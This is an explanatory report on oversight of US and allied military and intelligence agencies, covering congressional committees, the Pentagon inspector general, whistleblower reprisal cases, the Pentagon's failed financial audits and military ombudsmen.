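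The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014 and left the full report, more than 6,000 pages long, classified. It concluded that the brutal methods had not been an effective way to get information, and that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about them. The CIA admitted mistakes but rejected much of this. The staff had interviewed none of the officers involved, partly because a criminal investigation was under way. Republicans, who had pulled out of the study in 2009, objected to the lack of interviews. This is a serious gap, but the findings rested on the CIA's own cables, and officers' recollections would not have changed what was in them.

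The study came too late to stop the use of the methods, which President Obama had banned in January 2009, but it gave Congress a basis for turning the ban into law. The annual defense authorization act passed in 2015 limited interrogators from every agency to the methods in an Army manual.

### What a cleared group needs

Written records matter because people remember secret briefings differently. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, said that the CIA had not told her in 2002 that it was already waterboarding prisoners, but the agency's records suggested that she had been told. The CIA also claimed to have briefed former senator Bob Graham on four dates. After he checked those dates in his notebooks, the agency conceded that three of the briefings had not happened. Since 2010 the president has had to record which legislators hear of each restricted finding, and when. Under the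 Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Pentagon keeps the records of what it tells Congress about special access programs. In both cases the officials being overseen keep the records, so members still need their own notes.

Expert staff probably matter most. Senator Rockefeller was capable but could do almost nothing alone, and no group of senators could have read six million pages. But staff can't help without a right to see the documents. The covert action law entitles the intelligence committees to any material they request, but only with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, an exception that an agency can cite for almost any refusal.

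A cleared group also needs somewhere to take a dispute. Senate rules allow the full Senate to vote to publish a secret over the president's objection, but it has never done so. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, though colleagues could still remove them from the committee. Feinstein described the CIA's search on the floor without revealing the study's secrets. If she had been bound by the rules of a restricted briefing, even that would have been risky.

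A committee's staff and powers do not help if its members do not want to use them. Feinstein defended the NSA's collection of phone records in 2013 and confronted the CIA nine months later. She had the same staff and powers both times, but she was dealing with a different agency, which had treated her committee differently.

### A complaint that took nine months

A dispute in 2026 tested several of these conditions. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint accusing Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, of withholding classified information for political reasons. CNN (2026) reported that the Gang of Eight got access to the complaint only in February 2026, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that it existed.

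Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law set a limit of 21 days and accused Gabbard of trying to bury the complaint. Gabbard denied this, and her office blamed the delay on a long legal and security review and, according to The Republic, the government shutdown. *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reported that an inspector general had found in June 2025 that the main allegation did not appear credible. The Republican chairs of both committees agreed and rejected the complaint.

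They may well have been right about the allegation, but the Gang of Eight was poorly placed to judge. Its copy of the complaint was heavily redacted, and when members asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain advice and communications confidential. Mark Warner and Jim Himes called this refusal unprecedented in a letter published by Warner's office in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), and asked whether the president had actually claimed the privilege. They also pointed out that the director must tell a complainant how to approach the committees securely, even when an inspector general finds the complaint not credible. By late February Gabbard had still not done so.

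Democrats will gain subpoena power in January 2027, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies. A subpoena would force the administration to defend the privilege claim, though it would not settle it.

### Britain and Germany

Military intelligence is even harder to oversee than civilian spying, according to *Parliamentary Oversight of Military Intelligence* (Jasutis, Fuior and Vashakmadze, 2020), which surveyed parliaments in NATO countries for the Geneva research center DCAF. The services are often scattered across the armed forces, the laws on them are thin, and few legislators know much about them. Because outsiders see so little, few people study the subject, which leaves legislators with little expertise to draw on. The study found that oversight was weakest for current operations and for intelligence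 shared with other countries.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, whom Parliament appoints from the prime minister's nominees. It covers the three main spy agencies and, by agreement with the government, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence staff. It has clearances and can request documents, but ministers can refuse its requests, and it normally cannot examine ongoing operations. In 2018 it ended its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question officers it considered essential. The US Senate's investigators also had no interviews, but they had enough documents to finish their inquiry.

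The prime minister can also delay the committee's reports. In October 2019, Boris Johnson received a report on Russian interference, but he did not clear it before the election that December. It came out in July 2020.

Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel depends less on the head of government. The Bundestag elects its members, and the constitution guarantees its existence. The panel can demand files, question intelligence staff and visit their offices, although the government can refuse on limited grounds. Members may comment publicly on a particular case if two-thirds of those present agree, which gives them a way to object that Rockefeller lacked. Despite these powers, the panel missed German spying on friendly governments, which came to light after Snowden's leaks. In 2016 the Bundestag gave the panel a permanent commissioner with a professional staff to investigate between its meetings.

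Germany's parliamentary intelligence oversight panel covers the foreign, domestic and military counterintelligence services, but the armed forces also have intelligence units that the panel's founding law does not name. In Britain, no parliamentary committee regularly examines the special forces, because ministers refuse to discuss them. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that merging military and civilian intelligence functions could bring both under stronger oversight. It would be simpler to define a committee's authority by activity, so that the same overseers review a secret operation whichever service carries it out.

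## Inspectors general in the US Department of Defense

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General has well over a thousand auditors, evaluators and criminal investigators, many of them with clearances, while a senator briefed on a secret program may have only one aide to help, or none. From April to September 2025, the office finished four reports and advisories so secret that it could not publish even a summary of them, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress*.

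### Powers and limits

Congress created inspectors general for a dozen federal agencies in 1978 and added one for the Department of Defense in 1982. The president nominates the inspector general, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The law requires the president to choose without regard to party, for integrity and for skill in fields such as auditing, law and investigation. It also bars members of the armed forces from the job.

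According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*, the inspector general must report to the secretary twice a year, by the end of April and October. The secretary then has 30 days to send the report to Congress and another 60 to make it public. If the inspector general finds an especially serious problem, the secretary must pass on a special report to Congress within seven days.

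The Pentagon's inspector general can read the department's records and subpoena documents and testimony, though not testimony from federal employees. Superiors can order most employees to cooperate, but only the president can order the secretary of defense to do so.

Most of the office's work falls into four kinds:

- Auditors check spending and compliance with rules. One audit found that the military health plan paid $3,000 for a custom mouthguard in Iowa and $11,500 in Illinois. The office also oversees the yearly audit of the department's accounts.
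- Evaluators ask whether a program works. In 2025 they reported that the Navy, which needed to renew its aging fleet of cargo ships for wartime, had extended the life of only 6 of the 31 ships it planned to.
- Criminal investigators pursue fraud, bribery and theft. One of their cases sent a retired admiral, Robert Burke, to prison for six years in September 2025 for steering a contract to a company that had promised him a job.
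- Hotline staff take complaints from anyone and pass them to whoever should investigate.

The head of an agency normally may not stop an inspector general's work, but the secretary of defense sometimes can. Under section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the secretary may halt an audit or investigation, or block a subpoena, to protect national security when the work requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must then tell congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary has 30 more days to give them reasons. The secretary therefore cannot lawfully use this power without Congress finding out, although the committees may be unable to tell the public what they learn.

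### Inspectors who work for commanders

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own inspector general, usually a senior officer who answers to the leaders of the service. Below them, many bases and large units have an inspector who works for the local commander. This inspector knows the unit and can often fix a pay problem quickly. But a soldier who accuses the commander of misconduct is complaining to a member of the commander's staff. Australia avoids this problem with a military inspector general outside the chain of command.

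The department-wide office itself handles the cases in which local inspectors would find it hardest to be independent. It investigates generals and admirals with three or more stars, political appointees and other senior civilians. It sends many other complaints to the military services and may review how they handle them.

Even when the central office investigates a case itself, the services usually decide the punishment. In one case, the office found that someone in a Georgia National Guard intelligence battalion had illegally restricted a service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general. In September 2025 the Army reported that one of its generals had closed the matter without acting against the person responsible.

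### What the office finds and recovers

DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), published under the department's new name, covers October 2025 to March 2026. The table compares that period with the previous six months.

| | April–September 2025 | October 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and evaluation reports and advisories | 93 | 71 |
| Recommendations | 353 | 234 |
| Potential savings identified | $3.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
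| Money recovered through criminal investigations | $1.22 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Investigations of senior officials, reprisal and restriction completed | 16 | 15 |

The number of recommendations fell by a third. A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 probably explains part of the drop. The Partnership for Public Service also found that inspectors general across the government were doing less as their staffs shrank. One six-month period is too short to show a lasting decline at the Pentagon.

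The office also reported that it had returned $9.88 to the government for every dollar spent on it, up from $8 in the year to September 2025. The office does not define "money returned" in its summary, but the figure probably includes recoveries and some of the potential savings, perhaps those that managers accepted. The office's budget is roughly $500 million a year, or $250 million for six months. Counting only the $2.1 billion recovered would imply a cost of about $213 million, which is probably too low. Adding all $1.3 billion of potential savings would imply a cost of about $344 million, which is too high.

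However it is calculated, the ratio is a poor measure of how well the office works, because a few large cases can dominate it. Raytheon, a weapons maker, agreed in October 2024 to pay more than $950 million over inflated prices and bribery, and a settlement of that size can outweigh years of smaller ones. The office also shares credit for such cases with prosecutors and other agencies.

Audit savings are just as uneven. From April to September 2025, department managers made decisions on 83 of the office's reports and disallowed about $1.05 billion in costs. One audit, of money for replacing weapons sent to Ukraine, accounted for 97 percent of that amount. It also found that the Pentagon had inaccurately reported to Congress how it used the money.

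Most useful findings produce no measurable savings. An evaluation of child care centers on bases, listed at $0 in the table of savings, found that the Pentagon had no uniform process for telling parents about allegations of abuse, though the law required one. During the evaluation, officials ordered the centers to tell parents within 24 hours.

The backlog of recommendations is more informative. About 1,440 were still open on September 30, 2025, and the total had stayed between 1,340 and 1,505 since early 2021, so the Pentagon evidently acts on recommendations about as fast as the office makes new ones. Some are very old. In fiscal 2016 the office told the department to identify all the payments it makes in certain programs, so that it could estimate how many were wrong. The department still had not done this in 2025, when it failed for the fourteenth year in a row to produce reliable estimates.

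### Reprisal complaints

According to a fact sheet from DoW OIG (2026), the hotline received 22,341 contacts and referred 9,609 cases for action. Of the allegations in those cases, 31 percent concerned personal misconduct or ethics, 15 percent concerned reprisal or restriction (stopping a service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general), and 10 percent concerned contracts. If each case contained one allegation, about 1,400 cases concerned reprisal or restriction.

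Very few of these end in a finding by the central office. From April to September 2025, it closed nine reprisal investigations and substantiated one, brought by a security guard at a Honeywell site in Minneapolis. It also closed four restriction investigations and substantiated two. In one, a Navy captain had given a subordinate written orders not to communicate with "other entities", with no exception for Congress and inspectors general. These totals exclude investigations the services ran themselves. In December 2025, the office substantiated another reprisal case, at the Army War College (DoD OIG, *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, 2025).

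The rate was already low in fiscal 2011, when the office sided with military complainants less than 10 percent of the time. That figure comes from *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side with Military Whistleblowers*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that campaigns against government waste and abuse. GAO also found in 2015 that investigations took 526 days on average, almost three times the 180 days the law allows.

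The substantiation rate alone cannot show whether investigators treat whistleblowers unfairly, though POGO called the picture grim. If investigators substantiate 10 of every 100 complaints, commanders may have retaliated in only those 10 cases, or they may have retaliated in 50 and investigators missed 40. Retaliation is hard to prove because a commander can nearly always point to some other reason for a bad evaluation. Complainants may also mistake an ordinary setback for retaliation. Settlements complicate the count because they can compensate a real victim without producing a finding.

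A more useful check would be for outside reviewers to decide a random sample of closed cases again from the files, without knowing the first result. If they often disagreed with decisions to reject complaints, that would be much better evidence of bias or carelessness than any substantiation rate. This review would still miss service members who expected to lose and never complained.

### Dismissals, new complaint rules and the courts

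On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general by email. Shane (2025), in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*, reported that the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, was among them. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, to include detailed, case-specific reasons in that notice. Trump did not give the required notice, and the emails cited only "changing priorities".

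Storch and seven other inspectors general sued over their dismissals. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could send Congress the required notice and fire them again a month later. The notice requirement gives inspectors general little protection, since a president who obeys it only has to explain the dismissal and wait a month.

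Steven Stebbins, a career official, ran the office as acting inspector general for most of 2025. In his report for April to September, he said that the department had not tried to interfere with the office's independence or restrict its access to records. His statement is some evidence of the office's independence, although a president can replace an acting official even more easily than a confirmed one.

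On September 30, 2025, the last day covered by that report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that there would be "no more frivolous complaints, no more anonymous complaints." A memo required inspectors to decide within seven days whether a complaint contained credible evidence, and to track people who repeatedly made baseless complaints. Hegseth has clearer authority to impose these rules on the services' inspectors, who answer to his subordinates, than on the department-wide office.

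Hegseth's complaint about delay was reasonable, since an investigation can hold up an officer's promotion for a year or more even if the officer did nothing wrong. But seven days is very little time to test an allegation when the proof is in records the complainant cannot see. Anonymity matters most to people who serve under the officer they accuse. Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties expected a chilling effect on whistleblowers.

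The White House budget office, led by Russell Vought, withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general across the government. By the time of the president's budget proposal for fiscal 2027, more than 70 percent of the inspector general posts that require Senate confirmation were vacant, up from 32 percent when Trump took office, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. The proposal would give the Pentagon inspector general's office 6 percent less than it received in 2024, while inspectors general in cabinet departments would lose 12 percent on average.

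On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. A statute allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for cause. The decision strengthened the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch.

Inspectors general did not have Slaughter's protection against being fired without cause, so the ruling matters less for their dismissal than for their other protections. The case did not settle whether Congress may still require 30 days' notice and reasons for a dismissal, or whether a president may order an inspector general to abandon an investigation or withhold a report that a statute requires.

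### The case for presidential removal

Supporters of presidential control have a serious argument that applies to any president, not only Trump. Inspectors general are unelected, but they can read almost any file in the department, and their agents carry guns and make arrests. If an inspector general chases trivial cases, leaks, or lets important investigations drag on for years, voters can hold only the president responsible, which is hardly fair if the president cannot remove the official. President Reagan dismissed every inspector general he inherited in 1981, then rehired some after protests.

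The argument is stronger for officials who make policy. A trade commissioner votes on rules that companies must obey, while an inspector general can only recommend that others act. Voters also need information to hold a president responsible, and they will get less of it if the president can fire an inspector general for an embarrassing report. Requiring the president to give notice and reasons seems a fair compromise, since it leaves the decision with the president and helps voters and Congress judge it. But in 2025 nobody enforced the requirement in time to matter.

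Lawmakers may soon revisit these rules. Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, argues that inspectors general are caught between the executive branch's priorities and the independence they are promised by law, and that the debate over how to fix this is reaching a critical point.

### Hegseth's use of Signal

On March 15, 2025, Hegseth used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to tell other senior officials when American aircraft would strike the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Someone had added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the group chat by mistake. Goldberg published an account nine days later and most of the messages soon after. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee then asked the inspector general to investigate.

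The result was DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (2025), dated December 2. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. He also gave investigators few of the messages, so they relied largely on the text *The Atlantic* had published.

They could still compare that text with the department's records. The evaluation traced the details to an email, marked secret and closed to foreign nationals, that the commander of American forces in the Middle East had sent Hegseth the night before. A few hours before the strikes, Hegseth had sent the number of aircraft and the times of their attacks over an unapproved network. The evaluation concluded that this broke department rules and could have endangered the pilots if an enemy had intercepted the message.

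The inspector general did not conclude that Hegseth had illegally disclosed classified information. Hegseth pointed out in his statement that a defense secretary may decide whether information needs to be classified, and the inspector general accepted that he had this authority. Officials under him cannot use this defense and could lose their clearances or careers for sending the same message.

An acting inspector general investigated his own boss, Hegseth, for eight months and published unwelcome findings. Hegseth wrongly called the report a "total exoneration", but he kept his job, and its only recommendation was that the military command in the Middle East review how it marks classified material. In terms of the agency model, the office raised the chance of discovery but could not affect the chance of punishment. The discovery was also partly luck, since the office learned of the messages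 only because a journalist was in the chat.

### The Iran war report

The Senate confirmed Platte Moring, whom Trump nominated and Hegseth endorsed, as inspector general. In September 2026, Moring and the inspectors general of two other agencies issued a report on the first four months of the war with Iran, which began on February 28. Goldsmith (2026), a Harvard law professor who served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, describes in *Inspectors General Live!* how the report contradicted the administration.

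The inspectors general cited a finding by the Pentagon's own acquisition office that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". Hegseth and other officials had denied news reports that the war was using up American stocks of munitions and missile defenses, and Trump called the claim about shortfalls "mostly fake news". The report also described persistent shortages of solid rocket motors, explosives and skilled workers, though Trump and Hegseth had suggested that industry was keeping up with demand.

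The report also put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion through June 29 and confirmed that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases in eight countries. It counted four service members killed in July as deaths from the Iran war, but the Pentagon's official list put them in a separate category for overseas operations.

The inspectors general learned of the munitions shortfall by asking the officials who managed the stocks, and then published the answer. This evidence came from inside the department, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as the opinion of outsiders and suggests that the secretary could have learned the same thing from his own staff.

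Goldsmith says a Trump appointee published all this because Congress required it. Under section 419 of title 5, when an overseas military operation lasts more than 60 days, the head of the inspectors general's council must choose a lead inspector general from the Pentagon, the State Department or the US Agency for International Development, and the lead must report every quarter. Congress wrote the rule into the defense authorization act for 2013 and expanded it in the act for 2020. But the council did not announce its choice for Iran until June, after Senator Tammy Duckworth had asked about it, according to *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (Newhouse, 2026).

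The same law had already been tested in 2019, when Trump complained about the inspectors general's public reports on America's wars and told his acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, to stop them. Glenn Fine, then the Pentagon's acting inspector general, told senior officials that he had a legal duty to publish the reports and would continue. Several more came out over the next year. The White House pushed Fine out in 2020, after other inspectors general had chosen him to lead oversight of pandemic spending, but his successors continued the reports.

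A duty to publish on a schedule seems to give an inspector general some protection. Fine could cite the statute to explain why he was ignoring a president's wishes, and readers notice when a quarterly report is missing. Hegseth knew about the Iran report long before it came out. He might have tried to block it under section 408, but Goldsmith thinks it debatable whether that power applies, and he and the inspector general would both have had to report the attempt to Congress. The attempt could easily have drawn more attention to the shortfalls than the report did.

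The statute alone does not explain the 2026 report, which also owed something to Moring's judgment and to an administration that, for whatever reason, let it through. Trump ignored the legal notice requirement when he fired Storch, so a legal duty does not guarantee that this administration will comply. The office also published its Signal evaluation, which no statute required. The law leaves inspectors general considerable choice about what to disclose. They send Congress classified appendixes with some of their war reports, and a more timid official could have tried to put the munitions shortfall in one.

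The requirement may matter more as the list of operations grows. By March 2026 Moring was also the lead inspector general for the campaign against alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, and for an operation whose name is classified. The public can expect regular reports on the boat strikes, but for the secret operation it will probably have to rely on the congressional committees cleared to read about it.

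## The Pentagon's financial audits

The inspector general's office also leads the yearly audit of the US Department of Defense's accounts. More than 1,600 auditors worked on the audit for fiscal 2025. In November 2026 the department, which has about $4.7 trillion in assets, failed for the ninth year in a row to show that its accounts are reliable.

### What auditors test

For physical property, auditors check whether recorded items exist, whether existing items are recorded, and whether documents support the recorded values.

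In an invented example, an Army warehouse's records list 2,000 radios at $5,000 each. An auditor picks 100 radios at random from the records and looks for them on the shelves. Five are missing, which suggests that about 100 of the 2,000 are missing. The auditor then picks 100 radios at random from the shelves and looks them up in the records. Five have no entry, which suggests that about 5 percent of the radios on the shelves are unrecorded. The warehouse would then hold about 2,000 radios, made up of about 1,900 recorded ones and 100 unrecorded ones.

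A clerk who only counted the radios would have found nothing wrong, because the total is right. Yet somebody may have stolen 100 radios, while soldiers elsewhere wait for radios that are in the warehouse but not in its records. With five missing from a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 2 to 11 percent, so the auditor may need a bigger sample. The auditor also asks for invoices to confirm the $5,000 price.

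DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) reports that the department could not show that its records matched the Treasury's for an account shared by more than 50 defense agencies and programs. It also lists accounting adjustments made without supporting documents as a weakness, and puts total adjustments in the last half of fiscal 2025 at more than $859 billion. Moving $1 billion to the right account counts as a $1 billion adjustment, so the total does not measure lost money.

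In substantive testing, auditors count items and read invoices themselves. They must do more of this when an organization has poor internal controls, which are routine safeguards such as having one person order goods and another sign for them.

### What a disclaimer means

Auditors can reach four kinds of opinion. The department's separately audited units include the Army's main fund and the military retirement fund. DoW OIG gives these results for the unclassified units in fiscal 2025:

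| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The accounts are fair in all important respects | 11 |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair apart from a major problem in one area | 1 |
| Adverse | The accounts are seriously wrong | 0 |
| Disclaimer | The evidence is too poor to judge | 9 |

Journalists usually call a disclaimer a failed audit. Deccan Herald's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for the sixth straight year* explained that a disclaimer means reliable data are scarce, not necessarily that anyone misused money. The missing radios could have been stolen, or they could be in the building next door.

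But a disclaimer is not reassuring either. GAO pointed out in *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, that a department that doesn't know what stock it should have cannot readily notice when someone removes some of it. The department also cannot estimate how much fraud it suffers.

Even if the Pentagon received a clean audit opinion, fraud could go undetected. One contractor set up a second company, hid the connection and used it to resell items to the department at inflated prices, taking $48 million. An auditor checking the accounts could still have found every item in stock and a matching invoice for each.

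### From the first laws to the 2028 deadline

The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 introduced audits at large federal agencies, and a 1994 law required audited accounts from the whole Department of Defense starting with fiscal 1996. The accounts were so poor that the military retirement fund was the only major unit to submit any for fiscal 2001. Congress then told the inspector general to limit work on accounts that the department called unreliable. A later law required the department to be ready for a full audit by September 2017, and the first full audit covered fiscal 2018.

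The Department of Defense is the only one of the 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 that has never received a clean audit opinion. In 2021 it hoped to receive one by 2027. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 now requires one by December 31, 2028.

All nine department-wide audits have ended in disclaimers, but more of the separately audited units now pass.

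| Fiscal year | Units with clean opinions |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 of 24 |
| 2021 | 8 of 24 expected |
| 2023 | 9 of 28, with 3 still pending |
| 2024 | 11 of 28 |
| 2025 | 11 of 28 |
| 2026 | 14 of 25, apparently including some forecasts |

The 2021 figure comes from Breaking Defense's *As most military agencies fail annual audit, comptroller claims ‘steady progress’*, and the 2023 figure from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2026 figure comes from The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The other figures are from GAO. GAO's total of 28 for 2025 is higher than the inspector general's 22, probably because GAO's count includes classified agencies.

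Auditors also count material weaknesses, which are flaws in financial controls serious enough that a large error could go undetected. They found 20 across the department in 2018, 28 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. The drop in 2025 is weak evidence of better controls, because auditors closed one weakness after the department justified leaving certain foreign military sales and aid accounts out of its financial statements, and they merged another. Later drops could also reflect mergers rather than progress.

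### Old systems and F-35 parts

The Straits Times counts 149 financial management systems at the Pentagon, some built on 50-year-old code, while the department's inspector general counted 297 major ones for fiscal 2025. The two counts probably use different definitions, because the department planned to retire only 39 systems by the end of fiscal 2027, too few to explain the gap. The inspector general has also counted 2,000 connections between systems, any of which can lose or duplicate a record. Some failures are more basic, such as having no reliable way to cut off former employees' access.

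The department also owns tools, materials and parts that contractors keep in their buildings. If it has no complete list of this property, it has to trust the contractors' lists.

American forces and allied countries draw spare parts for the F-35 fighter from a shared global pool, which contractors manage. The Defense Department left the pool off its fiscal 2025 accounts entirely. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails (another) audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass* quotes the auditors, who could not calculate the size of the error because the department had no reliable data on the "existence, completeness, or value" of the parts. Without a list of parts to sample from, the auditors could not begin the warehouse test.

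In 2023, GAO reported that contractors had recorded the loss of more than a million F-35 parts, worth over $85 million, since 2018, and that the program office had reviewed less than 2 percent of those losses. In November 2026, GAO reported that the department still "struggles to account" for the parts (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon can’t track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds*).

The department has sent more than 300 auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency to check stock in warehouses around the world. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's comptroller, says they are closing gaps between the F-35 parts in the field and those in the department's records. But this takes the auditors away from their normal work of examining contractors' costs.

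### The ninth failure

On November 16, 2026, the day the results came out, Hurst told Reuters that the 14 units that passed held 56 percent of the department's assets and 86 percent of its liabilities. He said this was the first time that clean audit opinions had covered most of the department's assets.

The Pentagon says clean audit opinions will cover most of its assets and more than 90 percent of its liabilities, but these figures include opinions not due until January and February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026). The department expected better results in those months for a Navy fund and three agencies, two of which report in secret.

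The 56 percent is also weak evidence about weapons or spending. The Medicare-Eligible Retiree Health Care Fund, which pays for older veterans' medical care, brought the department above 50 percent. Such funds mostly hold Treasury securities, which are far easier to count than engines in a depot. Physical property makes up only $1.3 trillion of the $4.7 trillion. In fiscal 2025, the units with disclaimers held at least 43 percent of the assets but at least 64 percent of the money available to spend. They included the main funds of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

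### How the Marine Corps passed

The Marine Corps is the only military service to have passed a financial audit. It moved to a new accounting system in October 2021 and earned its first clean opinion for fiscal 2023, after a two-year audit that gave it extra time to correct its records. It passed again for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

The Marine Corps' controls were still too weak to rely on, so the auditors did most of the work by hand. They made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, with extensive physical counts of equipment and ammunition. GAO describes the labor involved but not its cost in dollars. Auditors must repeat most of this work every year because the Marine Corps still has seven material weaknesses, three of them in its computer systems.

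The Pentagon now wants to do the same for the whole department. Under a plan announced in early 2026, it will stop trying to fix every weakness before 2028 and concentrate on finding evidence for the largest balances. Hurst has called passing "ultimately a time problem" and hopes that AI tools, on which the department has spent $200 million, will match transactions and find documents faster. The department first aims to get a clean opinion in fiscal 2027 for a single merged working capital fund, which pays for supplies and repairs and charges the units that use them. The department-wide accounts are supposed to follow in fiscal 2028.

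The department is also reducing the number of separate audit opinions from 25 to eight. From fiscal 2027, an outside accounting firm will conduct the department-wide audit. The inspector general will hire the firm and made that decision independently, according to the Department of War's *Coordinated Changes to DoW Financial Statement Presentation and DoW OIG*. This independence matters because an organization that needs a clean opinion by a fixed date should not choose its own auditor.

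GAO thinks the plan could work but has doubts about the value of the resulting clean opinion. The department would delay repairing key controls for at least two years, and GAO warns that the deadline could tempt officials to take shortcuts. The Marine Corps holds just over 1 percent of the department's assets, so nobody knows whether auditors could do the same job on the Army, Navy and Air Force. Those services have far more sites and more kinds of equipment, although the work would not grow in proportion to their assets because a sample does not have to grow in proportion to what it represents.

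Merging the accounts will also hide some detail. The Army's working capital fund, for example, will no longer publish its own statements. Auditors judge errors by their size relative to the whole, so an error that would make a small agency fail its own audit might not matter in the department's. The results will also be hard to compare with those from earlier years, when 11 or 14 units passed.

### Are the audits worth the money?

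The department expects to spend $1.7 billion supporting the audit in fiscal 2027. That is less than 0.2 percent of the more than $1 trillion it spends each year, so fairly small savings would cover that cost.

Supporters of the audits can point to useful discoveries. From fiscal 2019 to 2023, the department found more than $16 billion of property it had not been tracking. That did not necessarily save $16 billion, because a forgotten building or an obsolete part may be useless. The Defense Logistics Agency offers better evidence. With more accurate inventories, it could fill about 59,000 overdue orders, worth $287 million. The Navy expected to save more than $100 million by shutting down 11 old computer systems, though it had other reasons to replace them.

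Critics reply that financial auditors do not ask whether the department needed what it bought. If the military health plan pays $11,500 for a mouthguard and files the invoice correctly, the accounts are accurate. Performance auditors, such as those at GAO, and Congress are responsible for judging whether a purchase made sense. A clean opinion therefore does not prove good management, but performance auditors and Congress also need accurate figures to make those judgments.

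The audits' benefits come mostly from counting assets and repairing the systems that track them, and very little from the auditors' opinion. Under the new plan, auditors will count many assets, but the records may become inaccurate again if the department does not fix its controls.

### Why budgets rise anyway

On December 18, 2025, the inspector general issued the eighth disclaimer and President Trump signed a defense authorization act of nearly $901 billion. Trump asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. Representative Kweisi Mfume, a Democrat, said he could not vote for such an increase while the Pentagon kept failing its audits, according to Defense News' *DoD faces mounting pressure to pass clean audit for the first time*.

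Few members of Congress have been willing to cut the Pentagon's overall budget because of its failed audits. They vote on military budgets with wars, rivals and jobs at home in mind, and a general cut would hurt troops before it hurt anyone responsible for the accounts. A disclaimer of opinion also gives members no particular program to cut, because it means auditors lacked enough evidence to judge the accounts, not that they found a program wasteful.

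Senate bills introduced in 2021 and 2023 would have cut 1 percent from the budget of any part of the department that failed its audit, but Congress passed neither. Missing the 2028 deadline would not bring an automatic penalty either. In the agency model's terms, auditors are now nearly certain to discover a failure, but the penalty is mostly embarrassment, which has probably faded after nine years.

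The audits have had some effect even though they carry no penalties. The number of units that pass has more than doubled since 2018, and Hegseth has said that anything short of a clean opinion by the deadline is unacceptable. But progress has been very slow for a requirement that dates from the 1990s.

Penalizing the department for failing the whole audit could make matters worse by increasing the pressure to take shortcuts to a clean opinion. Congress would do better to penalize failures to fix specific problems. In fiscal 2025, auditors repeated 622 findings first made in 2018, and the department had set no date for fixing 929 of its open findings. Lawmakers could withhold part of a headquarters' travel budget until it fixed its oldest findings, as they did to get overdue documents from Hegseth's office.

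## Military ombudsmen

An auditor can discover that an army has lost its radios, but is unlikely to hear that a sergeant is humiliating recruits or that an injured reservist has gone months without pay. Soldiers can take such complaints to an ombudsman instead of a superior, who may be the cause of the problem.

An ombudsman also receives complaints from many units and can spot patterns in small problems. The DND/CAF Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), from the office that handles complaints about Canada's defense department and armed forces, describes a reservist whose family lost its health insurance for no apparent reason and had to pay more than $3,000 a month. The paperwork had not reached the insurer properly. Another member reported that colleagues were losing coverage because nobody was sure who had to renew it. In June 2025 the ombudsman wrote to the head of the armed forces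 about the wider problem, a backlog that was interrupting reservists' coverage. Baril (2026) reported in *Marking time* that the forces had since dealt with the backlog.

### From a barracks to the Bundestag

German recruits learn about the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces at the start of basic training. A private who thinks her sergeant cancels leave to punish soldiers who report sick can write directly to the commissioner without telling her superiors. She must give her name and write alone, because soldiers may not petition the commissioner as a group. She can ask the commissioner to keep her name from her battalion, though in a small platoon the sergeant may guess who complained.

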